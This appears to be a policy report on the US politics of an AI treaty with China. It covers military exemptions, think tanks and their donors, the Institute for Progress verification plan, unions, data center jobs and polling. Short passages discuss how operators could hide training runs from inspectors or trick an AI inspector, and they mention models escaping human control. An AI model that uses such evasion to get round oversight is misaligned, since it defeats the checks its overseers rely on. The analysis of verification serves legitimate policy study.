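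Exempting military work from a treaty could turn a contractor's opposition into indifference. If a company expected a treaty to reduce its profits by $200 million, it could sensibly spend $10 million to make the treaty's defeat 10 percentage points more likely, because the expected gain would be $20 million. If the treaty exempted all the company's military work, the expected loss would fall to nearly zero and the campaign would no longer be worth paying for. The company would not support the treaty, but it would have no reason to contact senators who trust its judgment on defense. Presidents have also won senators' consent with new spending, as Barack Obama did when he promised to modernise nuclear weapons during the New START debate.

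How much the exemption would weaken the agreement depends on what it covers. If it covered training, each military could train models that civilian companies could not. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the optimistic speed assumed in the MIRI draft. An exempt site with 10,000 of them would pass the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours and reach the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's June proposal in about 12 days. Either government could also bring a civilian developer into a military programme, where it could continue training as before.

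Each side would then have to assume the other was doing this. China's government promotes close cooperation between its army and its technology companies, and American frontier developers sell to the Pentagon. An agreement that restrained only civilian training would not cover the models each side's generals fear most, and inspectors would have no right to enter the buildings where a violation was most likely. Such an agreement would also do little for safety, since a model that escapes human control is dangerous whether a company or an army trained it.

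The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar gap. It bans nuclear weapons but allows other military uses of nuclear material, so the standard inspection agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines. Arms control specialists have long worried that a government could use this exemption to hide material for a bomb. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines has made the problem less theoretical.

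A narrower exemption would cover the use of AI but not its training. The training limits would apply to everyone, including military laboratories, but armies could put any model trained within those limits into any weapon. Palantir could keep selling Maven, and Anduril could keep building the Fury. Governments could deal with autonomous weapons separately, perhaps by building on the Shenzhen understanding about human control. Inspectors would still need some access to military data centers, but they could measure electricity use and the connections between chips without reading classified data.

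This seems the better bargain for an agreement about frontier models, but a senator could reasonably ask what would happen if the country needed a stronger model in a war. Most arms control treaties deal with this problem by letting a country withdraw after a few months' notice, which would also give the other side a few months to prepare.

### How the think tanks divide

National security think tanks affect treaties differently from contractors, through staff who testify before committees, brief congressional aides and often move into government when the presidency changes hands. Senators who support or oppose an agreement can cite the think tanks' research to explain why.

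The Heritage Foundation expects its staff to follow a common institutional line, so it can back one side in a vote as an institution. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) take no institutional positions, and their scholars can disagree. Most of the works in the table date from 2025, before the employees' letter and Amodei's essays, so the entries in the last column are inferred, except the one for the Institute for Progress.

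| Institute | Relevant work | Probable view of binding limits with China |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | *Winning the New Cold War* (2023) set out a broad plan to counter China, including in technology | Would oppose them |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Its China programme chairman, Matt Pottinger, argued in 2025 for strict chip controls | Would oppose broad limits |
| Hudson Institute | Has published Sankar's commentary on defense and industry | Probably sceptical, though his views are not the institute's |
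| CNAS | A 2025 report on AI and nuclear weapons favoured risk-reduction talks | Open to narrow agreements |
| CSIS | Gregory Allen's 2025 research documented gaps in chip controls | Scholars would probably divide |
| RAND | A 2025 study of how to verify international AI rules | Open to them if the methods work |
| Carnegie Endowment | Scott Singer's 2025 analysis of Chinese companies' safety commitments | Open to them, starting with shared practices |
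| Quincy Institute | Argues generally for diplomacy and military restraint | Would probably support them |
| Institute for Progress | A 2026 plan for managing automated AI research | Stated: wants to prepare for an agreement, without committing to one |

Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In January 2025 he and Amodei wrote an article in *The Wall Street Journal* that called for stronger export controls to preserve the American lead. Amodei has since asked for coordination with China too, so support for export controls is a poor guide to someone's view of a treaty.

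The case for narrow agreements starts from easily described dangers that neither China nor the United States wants. Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and their colleagues at CNAS examined the use of AI in nuclear forces in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025). A false warning or a faulty recommendation could start a war that nobody intended, so both countries can gain from rules about human control without trusting each other on much else. This approach is limited in scope, because rules about nuclear launches don't restrict which models companies train.

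Singer's work for Carnegie bears on whether China would have anything to offer in an agreement. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he compared safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies with those that developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and found them similar in several ways. Similar promises give negotiators a common vocabulary, but they are weak evidence that the companies would accept inspection, because such promises have been easy to make and hard to check in both China and the United States.

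### The Institute for Progress plan

The most detailed case for preparing now comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy. Its plan responds to employees of frontier AI developers who asked for a way to pace automated AI research. IFP found good evidence that AI is taking over more of this research, but was much less certain how much that will speed up progress or how dangerous the result will be. It therefore looked for measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved small.

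IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague to guide policy and would replace it with a conditional rule. Governments and companies would first decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would move people and computing power out of that research and into safety work or into spreading existing AI through the economy. Because overall progress might still be faster than today, the rule is easier to sell to senators who want American companies to keep growing. But it would be harder to verify than a ceiling on compute, because an inspector can measure a data center's electricity use more easily than what its researchers are trying to learn.

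Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are domestic. IFP proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting the center place staff inside frontier developers. It also proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Two recommendations concern agreements with other countries.

Recommendation 22 is that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to develop compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. The guidelines would not be binding and would build on the Seoul commitments, which companies from both countries signed. The two governments would also discuss which verification methods each would accept and whether they or a third party should do the checking. IFP does not ask either side to commit to a pause. It compares the approach to the Cold War,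 when the United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with nuclear limits without trusting each other.

In Recommendation 23, IFP proposes that members of the existing international network of government AI institutes work with China and other countries on the same guidelines and methods. The network has ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union. Involving other countries matters for verification because American and Chinese developers both use large data centers in third countries, which inspectors limited to American and Chinese territory could not visit.

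The two recommendations depend on equipment that barely exists. By one optimistic count, only about 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. Like the MIRI draft, IFP would use power meters and spot checks that rerun a sample of past work. It also describes security features inside the chips that could report what the chips are doing without revealing the data. An AI inspector could examine sensitive files, report only whether the operator broke the rules, and then have its memory of the files erased.

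Each method has weaknesses. An operator could disguise a training run's power use or try to trick an AI inspector. IFP concedes that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as a rule that allows a training method only when its purpose is to make a model safer.

IFP proposes a contest to improve verification methods. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use them and develop ways to check one another. They could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The military research agency DARPA would fund prototypes, as its predecessor did with satellites that detected nuclear tests under the 1963 test ban. IFP would also build a complete data center that outsiders could verify.

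Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors had reached similar conclusions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, three using features in chips or devices attached to them and three relying on people, such as whistleblowers. Someone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the researchers warned that much of the technology was unbuilt or untested.

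Sceptics could object that officials who spend years developing inspections may want an agreement that uses them, and that Chinese engineers could learn about American chip security from the talks. IFP responds mostly through the design of the methods, which should work between parties that distrust each other completely. It also acknowledges that other governments may distrust equipment developed with American officials, but would accept this to save time. A joint programme would give China more confidence in the equipment but also more information about how to defeat it.

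### Whether a deal would give away the lead

These analysts disagree most deeply about the American lead in AI. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind. Someone who expects AI to decide the next war would consider this lead the country's most valuable military asset, and would see an agreement that let China catch up as giving it away in return for only a promise.

The objection is convincing against a fixed ceiling, which would let Chinese developers catch up, but less so against a waiting period that slows both countries equally. Even then, the leading country would lose some of the benefits of moving fast.

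Supporters of an agreement reply that the lead may not last anyway. IFP estimates that the compute needed to train a model of given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, compared with the MIRI draft's figure of threefold. At IFP's rate, a model that costs $1 billion in computing power to train today would cost $10 million in two years. Spies could also shorten the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and IFP says companies cannot currently stop a capable state from doing this.

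Opponents can answer that the United States should lengthen its lead instead of using it to bargain. IFP partly agrees. It estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China but has access to only about 10 times as much, because China also obtains chips through legal purchases, smuggling, foreign factories and rented data centers. Closing these channels could add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the total lead would exceed two years.

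That best case requires several difficult policies to work at once, and the estimate for copied outputs comes from companies that would gain from a crackdown. Even with a longer lead, a government would have to decide whether to negotiate. It could use two extra years to make its own models safe, to bargain from a stronger position, or to race ahead. IFP wants the first two, but analysts who oppose any deal might support the same export controls in order to race ahead.

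### Whether inspectors could catch cheating in time

Opponents' best historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its full scale only after Soviet scientists began defecting in 1989. The American government is easier to watch, since companies talk to journalists and employees can go to court, so an AI agreement could restrain the United States while China ignored it. Supporters can fairly reply that the convention had no inspections, and that its failure is a reason to include them in an AI agreement.

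Recent experience with chip controls supports the sceptics more. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Allen's research for CSIS described how Huawei used intermediaries to obtain more than two million AI chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite American controls. If officials could miss transactions this large, they might also miss a secret data center.

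But these failures happened without an international register of chips or any right to inspect factories. Buying chips secretly is also easier than secretly using 100,000 of them, because a site that size needs about as much electricity as a small city. The MIRI researchers expected intelligence agencies to find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. IFP favors using more satellites, informants and electronic surveillance to find such sites, since meters and spot checks work only at sites inspectors know about.

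Paul Nitze, who advised President Ronald Reagan on arms control, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. The definition does not require inspectors to catch every violation. For AI, it can be written as a simple condition. Suppose the American lead is *L* months, inspectors need *d* months to detect a secret programme, and American companies need *r* months to restart at full speed. If China advances at its normal rate during that time and American companies stand still, the United States stays ahead as long as:

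*d* + *r* < *L*

With a lead of eight months and a restart time of one month, inspectors would have just under seven months to find the programme. With a two-year lead, they would have almost 23 months. A longer lead makes an agreement safer to sign, so there is good reason to combine export controls with diplomacy. But under a fixed ceiling, the lead shrinks towards zero as China legally catches up, so even slow cheating could eventually put China ahead. A rule that preserved the gap would be easier to verify well enough.

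The condition concerns only who is ahead. If the fear is that a single model could escape human control, inspectors would have to find the programme before training finished. The time they would have depends on the number of hidden chips and the size of the forbidden model. The table assumes the same H100 speed as above.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
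|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

If inspectors needed three months to find a site with 10,000 chips, they could stop a run of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 10²⁵. A low ceiling gives them less time than a high one, although a model just above a low ceiling would also be less dangerous. Better training methods would shorten training runs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that takes four months to train today could be matched in 12 days next year.

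Detection is more likely inside declared data centers. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of jobs and a forbidden project needs 300 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the operator cannot predict which jobs will be rerun, hide jobs from the record or make a forbidden job look innocent. IFP's contest would test these assumptions.

A convincing trial would have to include both kinds of cheating. An experienced team, helped by intelligence officers, would try to train a forbidden model inside a monitored data center. Another team would hide a cluster somewhere in a large region while a separate group searched for it. Both sides of the debate should agree beforehand on what counts as success, such as finding nine out of ten violations before the training run is half finished while making few false accusations, which could wreck an agreement as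 surely as missed violations.

A good result would remove the sceptics' best technical argument, and a bad one would show supporters which limits they could not yet defend. IFP warns that no contest can match the effort a major intelligence service would make against a real treaty, so even a good result would leave some doubt. A good result also could not show whether an American president would act on evidence of cheating, or hesitate because the evidence was secret and the agreement popular.

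### Who pays the think tanks

Defense contractors and AI companies both fund think tanks that would advise senators on an agreement. The fullest survey is by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout for the Quincy Institute, which refuses money from defense contractors and campaigns against their influence, so it has a stake in the result. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) counted at least $34.7 million from large defense contractors to 50 leading think tanks over five years, including about $6.6 million to CNAS and about $4.1 million to CSIS, both among the largest recipients. More than a third of the 50 disclosed nothing about their donors, so the true total is probably higher.

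RAND gets most of its funding from the US government, including the armed forces. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported work at RAND, CNAS and IFP. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Microsoft and Google have appeared on the donor lists of CNAS and CSIS. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is a former trustee of the Hudson Institute, according to the institute's page on him.

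Contractor money does not predict these institutes' views very well. CNAS receives a lot of it and has published work supporting talks with China on nuclear risks. RAND, which is funded largely by government contracts, has produced some of the most detailed research on how to verify an agreement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Heritage probably oppose a deal more because of their general views on China and treaties than because of any money from weapons makers.

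Interest in verification correlates more closely with money from funders concerned about AI safety, which has gone to RAND, CNAS and IFP. But it is unclear whether the money causes the interest, because funders who care about verification look for researchers who already want to work on it, and the grants then let those researchers publish more. IFP also proposes that philanthropists and the government pay for a large expansion of the field, which could benefit researchers like its own.

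Comparing what the same scholars wrote before and after a grant would give better evidence about donor influence than comparing institutes, as would finding a case in which an institute published a conclusion that hurt a major donor. CNAS's research on smuggling is partly such a case, because stricter checks on chips would burden technology companies like those on its donor list. Donors can also influence an institute by choosing which questions to fund, and a published list of gifts would not show which research went unfunded.

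## Labor unions

Unions are among the most important allies of the Democratic Party, which will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. No large American union appears to have endorsed or opposed a binding international AI agreement. Most of the unions' demands about AI concern how employers use it. Construction unions have also made deals with companies that a limit on AI training would restrict.

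### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, published its first AI principles in October 2025. Delegates to its Minneapolis convention adopted a fuller programme in *Resolution 7* (2026). They want stronger bargaining rights, limits on workplace surveillance, copyright protection and better training. Employers would have to bargain with unions over how they develop and deploy AI, and would share responsibility with government and technology companies for a stronger safety net. Nearly all of this concerns how people use AI rather than how capable it becomes, so a company could probably follow most of the programme while training a superintelligence.

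The AFL-CIO came closest to an international position in *Resolution 9* (2026), which commits it to campaign with foreign unions for "a list of global standards" for the use of AI. These standards could be binding or voluntary. The same resolution supports continued American engagement with the Paris Agreement on climate, so delegates were willing to name a treaty they cared about. They did not mention an AI treaty, but that is only weak evidence of indifference, because they voted before the July employee letter and Amodei's September essay drew attention to pacing.

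Some union bodies have gone further on superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The signers backed the same conditional ban on superintelligence as FLI's October 2025 statement and opposed systems that can improve themselves autonomously. The declaration does not mention a treaty, and the Tech Institute's signature does not commit the whole AFL-CIO.

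Individual unions have focused on their members' jobs. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, Bomey reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026). California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed ban on driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twice, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. SAG-AFTRA has relied more on contracts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, studios agreed after the union's 2023 strike to get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to copy their image, and the union's chief negotiator said every later contract had included AI protections.

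The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents many call-center staff, backs a bipartisan 2025 bill that would require companies to give notice before moving call centers abroad and the Labor Department to track call-center jobs lost to AI. National Nurses United wants hospitals to show that an AI system is safe before they use it on patients.

| Union or federation | Main requests on AI | Position on a binding international agreement |
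|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Bargaining over AI, workplace limits, a stronger safety net | None known. Wants global standards for AI use |
| AFT | Advance notice, bargaining rights, a tax on technology companies | None known. Signed the call to prohibit superintelligence |
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for digital copies of performers | None known. Signed the same call |
| Teamsters | A human operator in autonomous vehicles | None known |
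| CWA | Notice of call-center moves and a count of jobs lost to AI | None known |
| National Nurses United | Evidence of safety before hospitals use AI | None known |
| Building trades | Union-built data centers and no moratoriums on them | None known. Inferred: would oppose a limit that cut construction |

Unions and safety groups already cooperate on domestic law. In a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in asking Congress for strong federal rules that could adapt to new risks. Safety groups therefore have contacts at these unions to draw on if a treaty reaches the Senate.

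### Data center work and the threat of automation

Construction unions gain directly from the AI boom. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and that the total for two years passed $133 billion. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. The electricians' union in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. The AFL-CIO estimates that data centers and their supply chains already employ tens of thousands of union members.

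These unions have also become the companies' political partners. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. In April it announced a labor agreement to build a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. The electrical workers and plumbers have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against moratoriums on data centers, Bomey reported.

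A cap on training compute would threaten only some of this work, because companies also need data centers to run models they have already trained. If training accounted for 40% of the demand for new data centers and a strict cap eliminated that demand, builders would lose $2.6 billion of work a month at July's rate. Electricians might install the power meters and slower cables that inspectors could require under the MIRI draft, but that would replace only a little of the lost work.

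Far more people work in jobs that AI might automate. The AFL-CIO puts the creative sector alone at more than 5 million workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy truck drivers and 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024. These figures count workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, not expected job losses, and most of the drivers and service representatives don't belong to a union. The builders' gains are also easier to organise around, because an electrician knows which project a moratorium would cancel, while a customer service worker can only guess whether and when they will lose their job to AI.

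Exposed workers may also gain less from a limit on training than they would expect. Even under the MIRI draft, employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, and self-driving cars, one of the Teamsters' main worries, might be exempt. A milder rule such as Amodei's waiting period would probably delay the automation of white-collar work by only a few months. Although a long halt could protect jobs that today's models cannot do, union members can get protection this year through a contract.

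The AFT's positions show that a union can oppose superintelligence without opposing the AI industry. It runs a training programme for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Bernie Sanders when he unveiled a national moratorium on data center construction, but she said her union did not support one, Mills Rodrigo noted. Opposing superintelligence is consistent with not supporting a moratorium, because data centers can serve existing models as well as train new ones. The AFT's positions suggest that it would look closely at what a treaty restricted before endorsing it.

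Unions split over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Congress has just voted on. The bill speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including data centers. According to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), the building trades strongly supported it, while the West Coast dockworkers, the flight attendants, National Nurses United and the National Education Association (the largest teachers' union) opposed it.

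Fear of automation does not fully explain the opposition. The dockworkers' letter to Congress was mostly about environmental reviews and rivers, and did not mention jobs lost to AI. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, mentioned people's concern for their jobs but wrote mainly about giving residents a say. Both unions objected to the bill "in its current form", so they might have accepted a revised one.

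The Senate passed BAAJA by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour, as Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Without those 15, it would have fallen well short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The building trades were not the only reason the bill passed, because the clean energy industry also supported it, and the bill's sponsors promised that data centers would pay more of their electricity costs. But the Senate voted about two weeks after voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Democrats who would not side with other unions against the building trades so soon after those results might also hesitate to do so over a treaty.

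### How unions changed the USMCA

Unions have traded their support for changes to an international agreement before. After Trump signed the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in November 2018, the AFL-CIO objected that the new agreement's labor rules would be hard to enforce. A government accused of breaking them could block the panel that would hear the case. The complaining government also had to prove that the violation had affected trade or investment. The United States had lost a case against Guatemala in 2017 largely because it could not prove a similar effect under an earlier agreement.

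Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi held off a vote while they negotiated with Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer. The three governments signed amendments on December 10, and the AFL-CIO's president, Richard Trumka, endorsed the deal that day. The amendments and the implementing law made four main changes to labor enforcement:

- Governments could no longer block a panel.
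- Panels would presume that a labor violation affected trade or investment unless the accused government proved otherwise.
- A new Rapid Response Labor Mechanism allowed the United States to act against a single Mexican factory that denied workers the right to organise. The factory could lose its tariff benefits, and repeat offenders could have their goods stopped at the border.
- Congress created a hotline for complaints, provided for up to five labor attachés in Mexico and set aside $180 million to support Mexican labor reforms.

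The House approved the implementing bill by 385 votes to 41 on December 19, 2019, with 193 Democrats in favour. The Senate approved it by 89 to 10 on January 16, 2020. In 2005, when the AFL-CIO opposed a trade agreement with Central America, only 15 House Democrats voted for the agreement, and it passed the House by two votes.

The endorsement probably explains only part of the difference. Rejecting the USMCA would have left NAFTA in force or let Trump withdraw from it, as he had threatened, so Democrats who disliked both agreements still had a reason to approve the new one. Rejecting an AI agreement would usually leave the US without one. The AFL-CIO also did not have every union's support, since the Machinists opposed the final USMCA.

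In 2021 the United States used the mechanism against a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, after irregularities in a vote on the union contract. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote and later elected an independent union. The AFL-CIO still defends the mechanism, but its 2026 delegates wanted to renegotiate the USMCA to stop companies from moving union jobs abroad.

The House vote gave unions much of their bargaining power. They would have less over an Article II treaty, which only the Senate votes on, so their best opportunity would be a congressional-executive agreement or implementing legislation.

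### Job terms in an AI law

Unions could ask Congress to put job protections in the implementing legislation, and China would not have to agree to them. The WARN Act of 1988 already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and Congress could lengthen that period when AI is the cause. It could also require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, as Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in 2025. A resolution in the AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume One* (2026) would go further, giving unions an enforceable right to negotiate before employers introduce AI.

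Income support is another possibility. Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

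Both bills are meant for workers displaced by AI, but a strict agreement would directly displace the people who build data centers. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, offers a model for helping them. If an agreement put 30,000 construction workers out of work and Congress paid each of them $1,000 a week for a year, the cost would be about $1.6 billion, or about a quarter of what companies spent on data center construction in July alone. The payments might soften the building trades' opposition, but they would probably still prefer the work. They would also have reason to distrust a promise of aid, because Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse. The AFL-CIO says the lapse has deprived nearly 200,000 workers of help.

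Delegates to the AFL-CIO's 30th convention called for stronger whistleblower protections in a resolution on workplace safety, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. These protections could also make an AI agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors would depend partly on engineers and data center staff to report secret training runs.

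Supporters of an agreement could reply that its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and that Congress can deal with jobs separately. A senator may want to keep AI under human control without wanting a new tax or more power for unions. Suppose a treaty had the support of 52 Democrats and 15 Republicans, exactly the 67 votes it needed. If a promise of job protections gained three Democrats but lost four Republicans, the treaty would fail by one vote.

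The USMCA is only partly reassuring on this point. Pat Toomey was the only Republican senator to vote against it, but a Republican president had negotiated it and its toughest labor terms applied mainly to Mexican factories. A rule about automation would apply to American employers, who would lobby Republicans against it. Hawley's reporting bill suggests that some Republicans might accept a modest rule, but he may not be typical, since he was one of only two Republicans to vote against BAAJA.

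The WARN Act's requirement for notice of layoffs was originally part of a major trade bill. Democrats had included it, and President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill in May 1988 mainly for that reason. The Senate fell five votes short of overriding the veto. Congress then passed the notice requirement separately, and Reagan let it become law without his signature before signing the trade bill that August. Supporters of an AI agreement could likewise separate it from a jobs bill, but unions would have good reason to insist that the jobs bill pass first.

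## What polls show about support for international AI agreements

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly, and many want the United States to work with other countries on it. In one survey, large majorities of both parties backed a treaty against autonomous weapons after hearing arguments on each side. But pollsters have rarely asked about a binding limit on AI training that covers both the United States and China, so estimates of support for one have to rely on related questions. The evidence suggests that most Americans would support such a limit at first, but that many would stop supporting it if they thought it would let China win.

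### Questions about treaties and international bodies

Five surveys come closest to the subject, but only one asked about a treaty. That was *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked whom people would trust to run advanced AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported a Gallup question about which countries the United States should work with. The other two come from groups that want stronger AI rules: the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published.

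| Survey | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30 to August 7, 2025; 1,202 adults | A treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour | Republicans 75%, Democrats 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10 to 11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 55% support, 26% oppose | Republicans 49%, Democrats 55% |
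| Vigers and Lall | 2025; national sample of adults | Whether to develop AI with other countries or alone | 42% with a broad coalition, 19% with the closest allies, 14% alone | Broad coalition: Republicans 30%, Democrats 58% |
| Sargent and colleagues | March and April 2025; 2,000 adults | Whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" came first, and partnerships led the named options | Not given |
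| Bryson Gillette | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | Who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI | International scientific organisations were among the top three choices | Not given |

The Maryland researchers wanted to know what people think once they have considered an issue, so respondents read a briefing on lethal autonomous weapons and judged arguments for and against a treaty before giving their own answer. Experts on both sides had reviewed the material to check that it was accurate and made the strongest case for each position.

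Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including the warning that the weapons might get out of control. 74% then supported the treaty, so at least 34% (60 + 74 − 100) must have supported it despite finding an argument against it convincing.

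This is the best evidence that public support can survive a debate about national security. The results by state are also encouraging for supporters, because a treaty would need the votes of senators from conservative states. In the most Republican states, where a quarter of the respondents lived, 71% were in favour, compared with 76% in the most Democratic ones.

Support had been seven points higher, at 81%, when the program asked in March 2024. Sampling error alone would not usually produce a fall that large, but the reason for it is unclear. The program also asked in both years about testing AI programs before use, and support for that fell by only two points, so people had not simply become less worried about AI in general.

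A ban on autonomous weapons is also easier to support than a limit on training. Most people can picture a machine that decides whom to kill, and giving it up would not affect their daily lives. A training limit is technical and might delay products they use. The question was also about "working to create" a treaty, which commits the country to less than a finished treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American companies.

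Sargent and his co-authors, all at RAND, asked about AI systems in general. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher. Most also cared about competition, with 72% giving American leadership in AI a 6 or higher and the same share rating their concern about Chinese leadership that high. But among those who chose a type of organisation to run advanced AI, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

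That figure overstates support for international control, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American. The researchers counted people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some may have chosen it because they distrusted every option. The question also concerned who should operate AI systems, a much larger role than inspecting them, so someone could reject a multinational operator and still want international inspectors.

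The researchers then estimated how each attitude was related to people's choices, holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Each extra point on the monitoring scale multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 therefore had about 2.8 times the odds of someone who rated it at 5 (1.23⁵). People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but this worry had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership. This suggests that safety groups could gain more by persuading people that AI needs watching than by calming their fears of China, although a correlation in one survey can't prove it.

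Gallup's question and the AI Policy Institute's are weaker evidence about an agreement with China, because both concerned cooperation with friendly countries. Gallup also asked about developing AI together, which need not involve any limits. Even so, coordination with allies was the least popular of 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party, and the only one without majority support among Republicans, at 49%. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so that figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, and a narrow majority may be in favour. But the gap between 49% and the 72% of Republicans who backed export controls is too large to be chance.

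In the Future of Life Institute's poll, support for international scientific organisations rose with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, tested people on 16 things that AI can or cannot do. Those with the highest scores most often wanted these organisations to decide how to develop advanced AI, while those with the lowest scores most often chose the technology companies. The result does not directly measure support for a body that enforces a treaty.

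### When a question mentions China or another cost

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held this view.

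These answers are more consistent with support for slowing AI development than for banning it. They are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since someone who wants AI to slow down may expect Congress to act without involving other countries.

Trade-off questions, which state a policy's drawback along with its benefit, are a harder test of support, and the answers depend heavily on the drawback. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in mid-September whether they prioritized safety or innovation, without mentioning a drawback. Gallup warned in its question that safety rules could mean slower development. Public First, a polling company, warned in an undated survey that responsible development could mean other countries like China taking the lead.

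| Cost stated in the question | Chose safety or caution | Chose speed, innovation or staying ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None (*Trump and AI*) | 76% | 12% |
| Slower AI development (Vigers and Lall) | 80% | 9% |
| Countries like China taking the lead (Public First) | 35% | 43% |

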